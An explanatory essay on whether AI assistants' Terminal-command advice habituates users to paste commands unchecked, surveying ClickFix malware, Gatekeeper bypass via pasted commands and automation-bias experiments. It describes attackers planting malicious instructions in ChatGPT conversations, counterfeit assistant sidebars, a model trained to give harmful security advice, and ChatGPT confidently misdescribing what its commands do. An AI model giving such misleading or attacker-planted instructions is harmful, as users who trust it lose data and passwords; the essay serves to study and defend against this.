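# Helpful AI assistants and exploitable habits of deference

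## The claim and the terms it uses

People often ask AI chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for help fixing computer problems. For example, someone's Mac has run out of disk space, and the assistant explains how to open a program called Terminal and gives them a line of text to paste into it. The person doesn't understand the line but pastes it anyway, and a few seconds later the Mac has twenty more gigabytes free. The advice was sound and the job took two minutes, so the person will probably do the same next time.

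Some security companies and writers argue that each success of this kind makes people more willing to follow later instructions without checking them, including instructions from a thief. The argument is plausible, but it has several parts, and no published study appears to have tested them all together.

### What a pasted command can do

Terminal is the Mac's command window, a program that runs typed commands instead of offering buttons and menus as most programs do. Windows has its own versions. AppleInsider, a news site about Apple products, says the great majority of users don't know about Terminal and that its access to the Mac is deep enough to be dangerous. A single line can delete files, change settings, or download and run another program.

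Programs that people download in the usual way go through checks before they run. On a Mac, the system attaches a hidden marker, the quarantine flag, to a downloaded file. When the user opens the file, a feature called Gatekeeper checks that it comes from an identified developer, that Apple has cleared it of known malicious content and that nobody has altered it. According to Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS*, the user must also approve the program before it runs for the first time.

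A pasted command can avoid all of this. Gatekeeper does not inspect one-line commands, according to *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, an account by the security company Huntress of an infection in December 2025. If the command fetches a program, that program may escape inspection too. *Subvert Trust Controls*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods, notes that files fetched this way may lack the quarantine flag. Apple has since narrowed the gap with warnings and blocks for pasted commands in macOS 26.4. Its *Terminal and script protections* explains that Apple added them because attackers responded to better defences against malicious software by persuading people to paste the commands themselves.

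### The four links

The claim is a chain of four statements, and any of them could be true while the next is false.

1. Following: people carry out the steps that assistants give them.
2. Lapsed checking: as the steps keep working, people stop checking them.
3. Carry-over: the lapse spreads to instructions from other sources.
4. Exploitation: attackers profit from the lapse.

Deference means acting on an instruction because of who or what gave it, without checking it. The person with the full disk showed deference by running the command unchecked because it came from ChatGPT. Checking means taking any step that could reveal a bad instruction before carrying it out, such as looking up the command in Apple's documentation. Deference is often sensible, since few people could work out for themselves what a command does. Overreliance is the mistake of following advice more often than its accuracy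 warrants, such as running every command from an assistant that gets half of them wrong.

Assistants also seem to suggest Terminal commands more often than human helpers do. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why does AI tell you to use Terminal so much?* (2026), an article on a website about Macs, observes that people mostly recommend ordinary apps to each other, while assistants recommend Terminal. It suggests that this is because language models work in words, and a command is easier to put into words than a series of windows and buttons. In the exchange it examines, about finding malware on a Mac, ChatGPT recommended five procedures, all of them commands, though ordinary apps could have done two of the jobs. This is weak evidence about how often assistants do this, because it comes from one exchange and one writer's impression of many others.

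**Lapsed checking.** This link has several names because researchers studied it in other machines long before chat assistants existed. Complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has been reliable, as when a user reads the assistant's first few commands word by word but doesn't read the thirtieth at all. Habituation is a weakening response to something that repeats without consequence. For example, a user hesitates the first time a box asks for the Mac's password, but months later types it without reading the box. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation over other available evidence, or to miss what the computer fails to flag. For example, a user deletes system files because the assistant named them, even though the user can see on the Mac's storage screen that videos fill the disk.

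Complacency depends on the system's good record and habituation depends on repetition, so both take time to develop. Automation bias, however, could be at full strength the first time somebody uses ChatGPT.

Users can also believe an assistant has a good record when it doesn't. One of the five commands in the Eclectic Light article searched the Mac's log for malware removals over the past year, and ChatGPT said an empty result would mean there had been none. But on the author's own Macs, the log went back about four weeks at most. A user who got an empty result would have seen what the assistant predicted and counted it as a success. By the author's account, none of the five commands did what ChatGPT claimed, yet a beginner could have run several of them and ended up trusting the assistant more.

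**Carry-over** is the spread of habituation, or of a habit, from one stimulus to another that resembles it. Researchers call it generalization. A user who has stopped reading the commands ChatGPT provides might also stop reading those on an unfamiliar web page that sets them out in the same numbered steps. Much of the claim depends on carry-over. Without it, a careless ChatGPT user would be exposed to ChatGPT's own mistakes and to whatever an attacker could get into its answers or onto its website, but would be as careful as ever everywhere else. That exposure is still serious, because in the Huntress case the malicious instructions were in a real conversation on ChatGPT's own site, where the habit needed almost no carry-over to apply.

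Assistants could make people easier to fool even if people stayed as alert as before. Ohio State University tells people not to paste commands of any type unless they normally do so as part of their job. This is a good rule while legitimate requests to paste a command are rare, because any such request is then suspicious. Once an assistant makes these requests every week, the rule no longer separates legitimate requests from malicious ones, and people lose a useful warning sign.

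**Exploitation.** Social engineering means getting a person to do something harmful by deceiving them instead of breaking the technology, as when a caller pretends to be from the IT department and asks for a password. MITRE's *User Execution* lists malicious copying and pasting as a separate technique. Its example is ClickFix, an attack that uses a fake repair, check or installation guide to get the victim to run a malicious command. Many ClickFix pages imitate a test that the visitor is human and involve no AI. A rise in pasted-command attacks would therefore be poor evidence for the claim unless other evidence linked it to the use of assistants.

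### Why a user might obey a malicious instruction

There are three possible explanations for why someone pastes a malicious command. The first is learned trust, which grows or shrinks with experience of the assistant. Months of good help may have trained the user to stop checking. The second is default trust, which a user has before any experience of the assistant, perhaps from news coverage or a general respect for computers. The third is impersonation, in which the attacker uses a name the victim already trusts. This works even if the victim has no habit of following assistants. The security company Bitdefender reports that ClickFix pages imitate Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and GitHub, and copy familiar requests such as prompts to restart an application or install an update.

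Only learned trust supports the claim in full. If people trusted assistants completely from the first day, attackers could still exploit them, but the assistants' helpfulness would not have caused the problem. The three explanations lead to different expectations about who falls for a bad instruction:

| Explanation | New users | Long-standing users | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned trust | Check more and obey less | Obey more as good experiences add up, and less after a bad one | New users obey just as often |
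| Default trust | Obey often from the start | Obey about as often, or less once they have noticed errors | Obedience starts low and climbs with use |
| Impersonation | Obey if they recognise the borrowed name | Obey at about the same rate as new users | Heavy users of assistants obey more even when the page carries no trusted name |

The best recent experiment gives some support to default trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that reliance on a chat assistant tended to be high in the first trials and fell only with evidence of error. But many people in 2026 have probably used a chatbot before their first laboratory trial, so some of that early trust may be learned. Older research on automation favours learned trust. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), which reviews that research, describes trust as something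 that evolves with experience. It also cautions that findings about older machines only partly explain how people respond to chat assistants, some of which remember their users and adapt to them.

Real cases mix the explanations. Huntress counted five kinds of trust in the one infection it investigated: trust in the search engine, in the website, in the familiar look of a chat, in the plausible content, and in the routine of pasting commands. Huntress traces that routine to programmers' forums, Apple's support pages and Reddit as well as to AI, so people had it before assistants existed. Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* combines two of the explanations when it describes victims as primed to trust ChatGPT because they have either used it before or heard about it nonstop.

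Comparing heavy users with new ones would not show whether assistants make people more deferential. Trusting people may take up assistants sooner and use them more, so heavy users could look gullible even if using assistants had not changed them. Heavy users may also have got better at spotting odd commands, which would hide a real loss of caution. A fair test would randomly assign people to several weeks of sound help from an assistant or to none, then show both groups a bad instruction from an unrelated source.

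### Who has made the claim

In January 2026, Chapman University in California warned its campus about a malware campaign that led Mac users to malicious AI chats through Google. The university said the bigger risk was "the habit it reinforces". It wrote that pasting commands from search results or AI chats was becoming normal, since technical staff already did it without thinking and AI had made troubleshooting feel effortless for everyone else. Chapman added that the usual browser warnings may never appear, because the user starts the action. It gave no figures on how many people paste commands or whether the number is growing.

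Others have made much the same claim with no more data. Kaspersky's *AI sidebar spoofing* describes an attack in which a malicious browser extension displays a counterfeit assistant, and says the attack could work because of users' "growing habit of blindly trusting" instructions from AI. Kaspersky believes that an assistant built into the browser conditions people to take its answers for granted. The company sells security software, and the attack was still theoretical when it wrote about it. The Eclectic Light Company concluded in March 2026 that AI is "training the unsuspecting to blindly copy and paste Terminal commands". Its article documents bad commands in detail, but the claim that AI trains people to copy them is an inference.

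The most careful statement came later the same month from Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. In *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters*, Kayser-Bril (2026) cites evidence that language models can change people's beliefs and reasons that they probably also strengthen automation bias. Someone who might have doubted a fix pasted from a web page a few years ago is likely to be far more confident in one from a chatbot. Kayser-Bril calls this "a largely theoretical argument" and reports finding no study of how language models affect the digital hygiene (everyday security habits) of people who are not programmers.

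Kayser-Bril also raises the best objection to the anecdotes, which is that people who blindly trust a chatbot might have done something foolish without one. A small survey of German computer repair shops did little to settle the question. Shops in Bonn and Schweinfurt had not seen any customers who had followed a chatbot's bad instructions, but one in Munich had seen several. Their chatbots had encouraged them to keep testing and restarting a damaged hard drive, which can make the damage worse.

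The missing study does not seem to have appeared since. Two papers from June 2026 are related. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* examines the questions about security that people ask language models and the answers they get. *HelpBench* rates the quality of such answers, some of which gave false reassurance. Both papers cover only the conversation, so what people do afterwards remains an open question.

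The closest thing to an answer is *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), which came out five months before Kayser-Bril's article. In its experiment, 15 people set up a Windows computer with a chatbot's help and followed deliberately bad security advice in 16 of 30 tasks. None were security professionals, though four had programming jobs. Some followed advice they doubted, apparently because they did not know what else to do, and neither learned nor default trust explains that very well. The experiment had no group working without a chatbot, so it cannot show that the chatbot made anyone less careful than they would have been alone. Every participant also received sound advice on three tasks before the bad advice began, so the experiment cannot show whether they learned to trust the chatbot during those tasks or trusted it from the start.

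## Why people stop checking advice that is usually right

Checking an instruction takes effort every time, and if the instructions are nearly always good, checking rarely finds a problem. It could therefore be sensible for people to check somewhat less.

### What a check is worth

Let p be the chance that an instruction is harmful, q the chance that a check would reveal the harm, L the loss if the user goes ahead with a harmful instruction, and c the cost of checking. On average a check saves p × q × L, so it pays when

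p × q × L > c

Suppose, using made-up figures, that one instruction in 100,000 is harmful, a check catches half of the harmful ones, and a victim loses $5,000. Each check is then worth 0.00001 × 0.5 × $5,000, or 2.5 cents. If the user's time is worth $14.50 an hour, that equals about six seconds, and hardly anyone can look up a Terminal command that quickly. If one instruction in 1,000 were harmful, the same check would be worth $2.50, or about ten minutes of the user's time.

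At the lower rate, a user who pastes commands unchecked shows deference but not overreliance. So people can stop checking, which is the second link in the claim, without making a mistake. The user makes a mistake when p rises and they keep pasting unchecked, perhaps because a stranger's web page looks much like an assistant's answer.

q matters as much as p. A value of one half is high for a beginner, who can't tell a line of code that clears out old files from one that steals passwords. With q at 0.05, a check at the higher rate of harm is worth only 25 cents, or about a minute. The people who understand least therefore have the least to gain from checking. This fits a finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, that users defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify. The lack of a check worth making may also partly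 explain why some participants in the experiment by Lit and colleagues followed advice they doubted. They could still have refused, but a user who refuses advice usually gives up something that would have worked.

### Herley's case for ignoring security advice

The economic argument is older than chat assistants. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, the Microsoft researcher Herley (2009) argued that people who ignore security advice are mostly being rational. He proposed that advice does more harm than good unless its cost is below Δp × H, where H is the harm a victim suffers and Δp is how much the advice lowers the chance of becoming one. The inequality above is the same, but with p × q in place of Δp. The figure of $14.50 an hour is also Herley's, and is twice the American minimum wage.

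Herley's main example is phishing, in which a fake message or website tricks people into giving up a password. By the estimate he used, phishing caught 0.37% of users a year. If each victim spends ten hours clearing up, the average user loses 2.2 minutes a year. Reading web addresses closely enough to spot the fakes might take a minute a day, or 365 minutes a year, which is 164 times the time lost to phishing itself. The trade-off was even worse for certificate errors, the warnings a browser shows when a site can't properly prove its identity. Herley knew of no evidence that one had ever saved anybody from harm. Phishing sites hardly ever used certificates, so they didn't set off the warning.

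Platt (2011), in *Don't Get Me Started*, a column for programmers, accepted all this and blamed designers for giving users instructions that the designers should have known users wouldn't follow.

Herley himself raises some of the objections to his argument. He grants that much of the advice does reduce risk, and that for most attacks nobody knows how many people become victims. Without that figure, nobody can show that the advice costs more than it saves, which weakens his own case too. Phishing is his best example because he has an estimate for it. He also wants advice aimed at the people most at risk. His argument counts against making everyone check everything, but much less against looking up the occasional command that downloads a program or asks for a password.

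Pasted commands also differ from phishing in what the victim stands to lose. Phishing cost users little, partly because American banks refunded most of the stolen money, but a bank can't undo the theft of private files. If the computer belongs to an employer, much of the loss falls on the employer, and the user has little reason to take that into account.

Herley also takes p as given, although attackers partly determine it. When fewer people check pasted commands, attackers earn more from each malicious command and will make more of them. Skipping the check can therefore increase the danger for everyone later, even when it is the right choice for each user now.

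### What a clean record can show

Herley also thinks that users understand risks better than experts do, because users respond to what usually happens, while experts respond to the worst that could happen. This is persuasive for common harms, but one person's experience contains very little information about rare ones.

Suppose each instruction has the same small chance r of being harmful. The chance of n harmless instructions in a row is then (1 − r)ⁿ. After such a run, the user can rule out, with 95% confidence, any r that would have made the run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after thirty harmless instructions, the user can rule out an r above about 10%, and after three hundred, above about 1%.

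That is far from one in 100,000. In the made-up example, a two-minute check costs 48 cents and is worth making if p is above roughly 1 in 5,200. A user would need about 15,500 instructions in a row without a bad one to establish from experience alone that p is lower than that, which would take thirty years at ten a week. A user who stops checking after a good month may be right to stop, but one good month is weak evidence for that decision.

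People also hear about others' experiences, and the pooled record of millions of users is long enough to measure a very small p. But users may count a command as a success even if it quietly copied their passwords. The 3/n bound also holds only if failures arrive at random and at a steady rate. An attacker chooses when and where to strike, so three hundred good answers from ChatGPT are no evidence about a page that the attacker put online this morning.

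Dratsch and colleagues ran an experiment on much the same schedule a patient attacker would use. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the shares were 82.3% and 45.5%. After ten correct suggestions, the exact upper bound on the error rate was about 26%, lower than the 30% error rate that followed.

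The experiment shows how far specialists will follow a bad suggestion after a good start. Like the experiment by Lit and colleagues, it can't show how much the good start contributed, because every participant had one.

### Cockpits and control rooms

The classic evidence that people relax as they get used to a machine comes from flight simulation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. The routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions for some participants, while its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, those whose routine had constant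 reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures.

This supports the idea that people stop checking, with two qualifications. The constant condition included a consistently poor routine as well as a consistently good one, so consistency may matter more than quality. The effect also disappeared when monitoring was people's only task, because they then caught failures very efficiently regardless of how the routine behaved.

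Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) recounts a 1999 experiment in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid that prompted them in addition to their instruments. The volunteers with the aid had a much lower response rate than those who had only their instruments. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which researchers call omission errors, when the person misses a problem that the aid didn't flag, and commission errors, when the person acts on a wrong recommendation. Someone who wipes a disk without a backup because the assistant never mentioned making one has made an omission error. Pasting a malicious command that the assistant recommended is a commission error, the kind that matters most for the claim.

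In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey explained both problems by attention. When several tasks compete for their limited attention, people shift it away from the one a machine seems to be handling. This makes them less likely to notice that the machine has missed something or that its recommendation conflicts with other evidence in front of them. On this account, a person can stop checking without ever deciding that the machine deserves trust. The review found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

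Letting people see an aid fail during training works better than warning them that it might, but only up to a point. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. In training, some of them saw the aid miss faults, while the others only heard that it might. Those who saw the misses watched more closely for missing alarms and made fewer omission errors. But they still trusted the aid's diagnoses and made as many commission errors as the others.

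A similar simulation, also with 24 people, had a more encouraging result. Experiencing rare failures of the aid in training led participants to examine more of the available evidence before they acted on its diagnosis. Those who followed false recommendations tended to have examined the least evidence, although some others who examined little did not follow them.

These samples are tiny, but missed alarms led people to doubt the aid's alarms and not its diagnoses. If that is typical, an assistant's everyday mistakes may not prepare users well for an attack. A user who sometimes gets an error message after pasting a command learns to expect error messages but may still not expect a command to steal from them.

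In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and found that failures affected behaviour more than periods when it worked well. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the learned-trust explanation, in which each success adds a little trust. One visible mistake could undo the effect of many successes, and assistants make visible mistakes fairly often.

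### Physicians and language models

A chat user asks a question, reads the answer and carries out the instruction by hand, often with nothing else to do. A pilot watching a panel has several jobs at once, and the machine acts by itself unless the pilot steps in. The single-task result of Parasuraman and colleagues suggests that the chat user should be fairly alert. But the pilot has instruments to compare with the aid, while the person with the full disk may have nothing to compare with ChatGPT. Chat assistants also write fluent, confident prose, which *Augmentation or erosion* says could plausibly make automation bias more likely, though it found no study that had tested this directly.

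The best controlled trials with language models come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers randomly gave half of them ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians given the ordinary recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. It was presumably larger on the cases with errors, since they made up only half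 of the total.

The trial is evidence about the first link, following advice. Every physician had some access to AI advice, so part of the gap could come from not getting good advice in three cases. Other research suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the level they had reached without AI advice.

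Kayser-Bril's objection to the anecdotes, that people might have gone wrong without the machine, applies to physicians too. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a good way to measure this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients, some with suggestions from an AI assistant on the screen and some without. In the consultations without, the assistant still produced its suggestions in the background. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it did so 38.8% of the time. More than half of the apparent deference, then, was ordinary error that the doctors shared with the machine. The remaining 17 points were not statistically significant. Overall the assistant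 raised the share of cases in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. (One of the three researchers works for the company that makes it.)

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians on questions about skin disease. Each physician answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians were not deferring blindly. In 31 of the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the original answer.

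The outcome in those 48 cases depended on the citations. Physicians stuck to their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no source supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. These physicians were checking, in a way, but the check made things worse because the system they were checking had also picked the evidence. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which wrong answers came with convincing sources, so those may have been the harder questions. Still, the formula above assumes that a check either catches a bad instruction or changes nothing, and a check that misleads the person making it looks like a third possibility. A user who asks an assistant whether a command it suggested is safe is making the same kind of check.

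*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much lower rate among medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with help from an AI system that was not a language model. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it did make the resulting estimates worse. The physicians in the skin-disease study gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right at first and the AI was wrong, or 35%. The 560 assessments also include those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Counted that way, the skin-disease figure is 17 of 736 decisions, or about 2%. The low figures describe the risk in ordinary use, when most advice is good. An attacker's advice is always bad, so the 35% is closer to what an attacker could hope for.

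Deference may also be weaker in real clinics. The trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with those of physicians without one, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. This is decent evidence that physicians weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but it would not reveal a handful of cases in which someone accepted a bad suggestion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. Physicians with real patients are accountable in ways that volunteers working on written cases are not.

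Unlike the person with the full disk, all these physicians could form their own opinion first and weigh the advice against it. A beginner who asks ChatGPT for a Terminal command has no earlier answer to compare with the advice, so the medical figures may understate how often beginners follow bad advice.

### When not checking becomes a habit

The economic account and the trust experiments both treat checking as a decision, however rough, but a habit, as psychologists use the term, is a response that a familiar cue triggers more or less automatically. It forms when someone repeats the response in the same circumstances and a reward tends to follow. With enough repetition, the cue alone triggers the response, and the person no longer thinks about the reward.

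Parts of this fit the use of assistants well. The cue could be a numbered list of steps with a box of code and a copy button. The response is always to copy, paste and press Enter. The reward is quick and obvious because the problem goes away. Checking a good command brings no such reward, only a delay.

Other parts of the habit explanation fit badly. Habits need frequent repetition, and most people don't repair their computers every day. A programmer who takes commands from an assistant all afternoon is much more likely to form the habit than someone who does it four times a year. Opening Terminal is also unusual and rather deliberate for most people, which gives them a moment to think. None of the experiments above measured habit in this sense. People in them monitored less and accepted wrong advice, which trust or divided attention could explain equally well.

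These explanations predict different behaviour when the danger changes. Suppose a long-standing user learns that an assistant has begun giving out malicious commands. If the user stopped checking because a harmful command seemed unlikely, the news should make them start again. If pasting has become a habit, they may believe the news and still paste the next command before remembering it.

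## Whether reliance on chat assistants grows with use

The trials with physicians can't show whether an assistant's good record makes people more willing to follow its bad advice, because none of them varied the record. Jones and colleagues did vary it, in four experiments that appeared in November 2026. They gave some people an assistant that was always right and others one that was often wrong, and then had both assistants argue for something false.

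### Four good answers and then a bad one

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. One question was which is smoother, a billiard ball or an exact model of the Earth shrunk to the same size. The students got about half right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, the language model GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers afterwards. The model argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it.

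In the first four chats, the advisor argued for the right answer every time with one group of students, half the time with a second group and never with a third. The researchers warned all the students that the advisor might be wrong and revealed the correct answer after each chat. In the fifth chat, the advisor always disagreed with the student and was right about half the time.

Students switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth chat 95% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier chats, 80% of the time if it had been right in half of them, and still 61% of the time if it had been wrong in all of them. When the previously reliable advisor argued for a false answer, it convinced 23 of 24 students (96%). The fifth question was one the student felt unsure about, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

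Between the first and fourth chats, the always-right advisor's success rate when it disagreed with the student rose from 80% to 95%, while the always-wrong advisor's fell from 56% to 35%. The learned-trust explanation predicts the rise, but those 15 points represent only about three students, because an average of 21 students in the always-right group faced a disagreement in each chat. The advisors' records can't explain the gap in the first chat, since neither advisor had one yet. True answers were probably easier to argue for.

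### When nobody reveals the right answer

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 new students but without telling them the correct answers. The advisor's record then made no difference. In the fifth chat, students switched 90% of the time if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time and 89% if it had always been wrong. The switching rate didn't rise or fall over the earlier chats either. Students rated the always-right advisor as making fewer errors than the other two, but this didn't change how often they followed it.

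Students who never learned whether the advisor was right deferred to it about as much as those who had watched it get four answers right. The researchers had expected students to distrust the advisor at first and defer to it once it had proved itself. Across the first chats of both experiments, the advisor persuaded 84% of the students who disagreed with it when its answer was true, and 57% when its answer was false. Students had felt sure of their answers to these early questions, so more than half of those who were right gave up a confident, correct answer to an advisor they had just met. This is good evidence for default trust, or at least for trust carried over from other assistants.

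The third experiment was harder on the advisor. The last question was one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence (95% on average), and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly decided which of the 420 students would get feedback. They also replaced the conversation for about half of the students with a hint, a single sentence that named an answer and gave no reasons. Overall, conversations changed students' minds 42% of the time and hints 17% of the time. The share who switched to the wrong answer depended heavily on feedback:

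| Form of advice | Advisor had always been right | Advisor had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

The two differences in the rows without feedback are small enough to be due to chance. People learned from the advisor's record only when they were shown it.

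Someone who pastes a command gets only part of this feedback. They see whether it freed up disk space, but not whether it also stole a password.

### How trust can start high and still rise

The third experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that people can gain trust in an AI assistant from its good record, although the paper concludes that trust is mostly "lost rather than gained". Students who knew that the advisor had been right four times followed its wrong advice 67% of the time, compared with 38% for students whose advisor had been equally good but who got no feedback. With roughly 50 students in each group, that gap is unlikely to be chance. Part of it may be lost self-confidence, because the feedback also showed students that they had been wrong about two questions they felt sure of. But students with the always-wrong advisor also learned that they had been wrong about those questions,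 and only 21% of them followed its advice.

The first two experiments show hardly any gain of this sort. The advisor convinced 95% of students who had seen it succeed and 90% of students who had no feedback. This is probably because students had no firm opinion on the last question in those experiments, so nearly all of them followed the advisor regardless of its record. In the third experiment students had a firm opinion, and the advisor's good record helped to overcome it.

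If this is right, the person with the full disk is more like the students in the first two experiments. That person has no opinion about what a line of code does, so default trust may be enough to make them paste it, and months of good help would change little. Learned trust would matter more for a user who has some reason to hesitate, such as a warning on the screen or a vague memory that people shouldn't paste commands from the internet. The claim about habit should therefore apply most to those users. None of the four experiments involved commands, though, so this is an extrapolation.

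The fourth experiment compared AI advisors with human ones. The researchers recruited adults online, gave everyone feedback and assigned 263 of them an advisor, either the language model GPT-5 or another participant. Over all five chats, the AI got people to settle on its answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the human advisors. The AI already led in first chats where participant and advisor disagreed, by 83% to 50%.

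A good record clearly made only the AI advisors more persuasive. In the last chat, AI advisors that had always been right convinced 90% of people, compared with 55% for those that had been right half the time. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be chance. The researchers didn't tell people which kind of advisor they had, but 94% of those who talked to the AI realised what it was. People may expect software to behave consistently and so give more weight to its record. The human advisors may also have earned less credit for being right because they often explained the right answer badly, as when one told a partner that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity".

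The experiment also measured whether trust grew. The reliable AI convinced 83% of people in the first chat and 90% in the last, a rise that could be due to chance. But this comparison was biased against the learned-trust explanation, because most of the claims in the first chats were true and only half of those in the last chats were. In a fairer comparison that the researchers added afterwards, the AI's success rose from 74% to 90%. That rise was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when they calculated the starting level another way. So a good record probably increases trust in an AI, but the increase is much smaller than the trust people already have in the first conversation.

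All of this happened within one sitting, and chats in the first experiment lasted little more than a minute on average. Jones and colleagues also told people not to consult outside sources. Their results concern the first part of the claim, that people follow advice, and provide little evidence about how checking changes over months of use.

### Sound security advice, then harmful advice

Lit and colleagues came closer to the everyday situation of following an assistant's instructions on a computer. They asked 15 people to imagine that a new employer had sent them a laptop and a chatbot to help set it up. Each person had five tasks on a Windows computer: choosing a password and setting up antivirus software, a firewall, disk encryption and a screen lock. The chatbot gave mostly sound advice on the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained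 to give harmful advice, such as using a password of three or four characters or turning off the screen lock. The order of the tasks varied, so different people got bad advice on different tasks.

Eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' other count, that people followed bad advice in 16 of 30 tasks, because the first eight people, with two tasks each, would account for all 16 and leave none for the other four. By either count, people followed at least half of the bad advice.

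The bad advice often worked on people who didn't believe it. The researchers classified people's trust from their ratings, comments and actions, and found distrust in 17 of 28 tasks with bad advice, compared with 8 of 42 with the chatbot that gave sound advice. One participant who disliked AI and hadn't used a chatbot in the past month still opened two firewall ports on the chatbot's advice. Another, who had no experience with firewalls, followed the firewall instructions with "little confidence in their correctness".

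Trust seemed to depend most on whether the chatbot's directions through the Windows menus worked. People trusted the chatbot more when they found a button where it said the button would be, even if pressing it was a mistake, and less when they couldn't find the button, even if the advice was sound. One person tried to follow the firewall advice in the wrong program, failed, and stopped trusting the chatbot completely. This fits the older experiments in which people learned nothing about wrong diagnoses from missed alarms. Users can see at once that a menu is missing but can't see that a setting is dangerous, so a malicious assistant could build up an excellent record by giving accurate directions.

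The sound advice may have made participants more willing to accept the bad advice, but the experiment can't show this because everyone received the sound advice first. The experiment also had no group working without a chatbot.

The participants had no internet access, so they couldn't look up whether short passwords are safe, and the instructions for every task told them to ask the chatbot. They could only obey, refuse or rely on what they already knew. This makes the experiment a poor guide to how often people would check if they could. It is also very small. Even if the 15 participants had been a random sample of computer users, a result of eight out of 15 would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from 27% to 79%.

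The details about where the trust came from mostly suggest that people did not learn it through use. Their trust in the harmful chatbot showed no relation to the order of the tasks. One woman over 50, who hadn't used a chatbot in the past month, trusted both the sound and the harmful version throughout. But a handful of cases is weak evidence, and the three tasks with the sound version took up only part of a single session.

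### How often people look for themselves

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, two-thirds of whom used chatbots every day. 67% agreed that they double-check what a chatbot tells them before acting on it. Their trust in chatbots had no detectable relation to how much they said they checked. If the same were true of how much they actually checked, it would be a serious problem for the claim that reliance grows with use, because growing trust wouldn't lead to less checking.

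But people who know they should check may say they do even when they don't. Pyae also measured trust and checking with one question each, and recruited mainly students in technical subjects. A weak negative relation between trust and checking appeared without the five people who had given the same answer to every question, though it could still be due to chance.

Recordings of what people do are less flattering. Most assistants now link to the web pages behind an answer, so researchers can count how often people open them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. With every assistant, the students hovered over or clicked on a source less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students had been asked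 to evaluate the answers, so people using assistants for other tasks would probably open even fewer sources. However, the sample was small, and the assistants were those of mid-2025.

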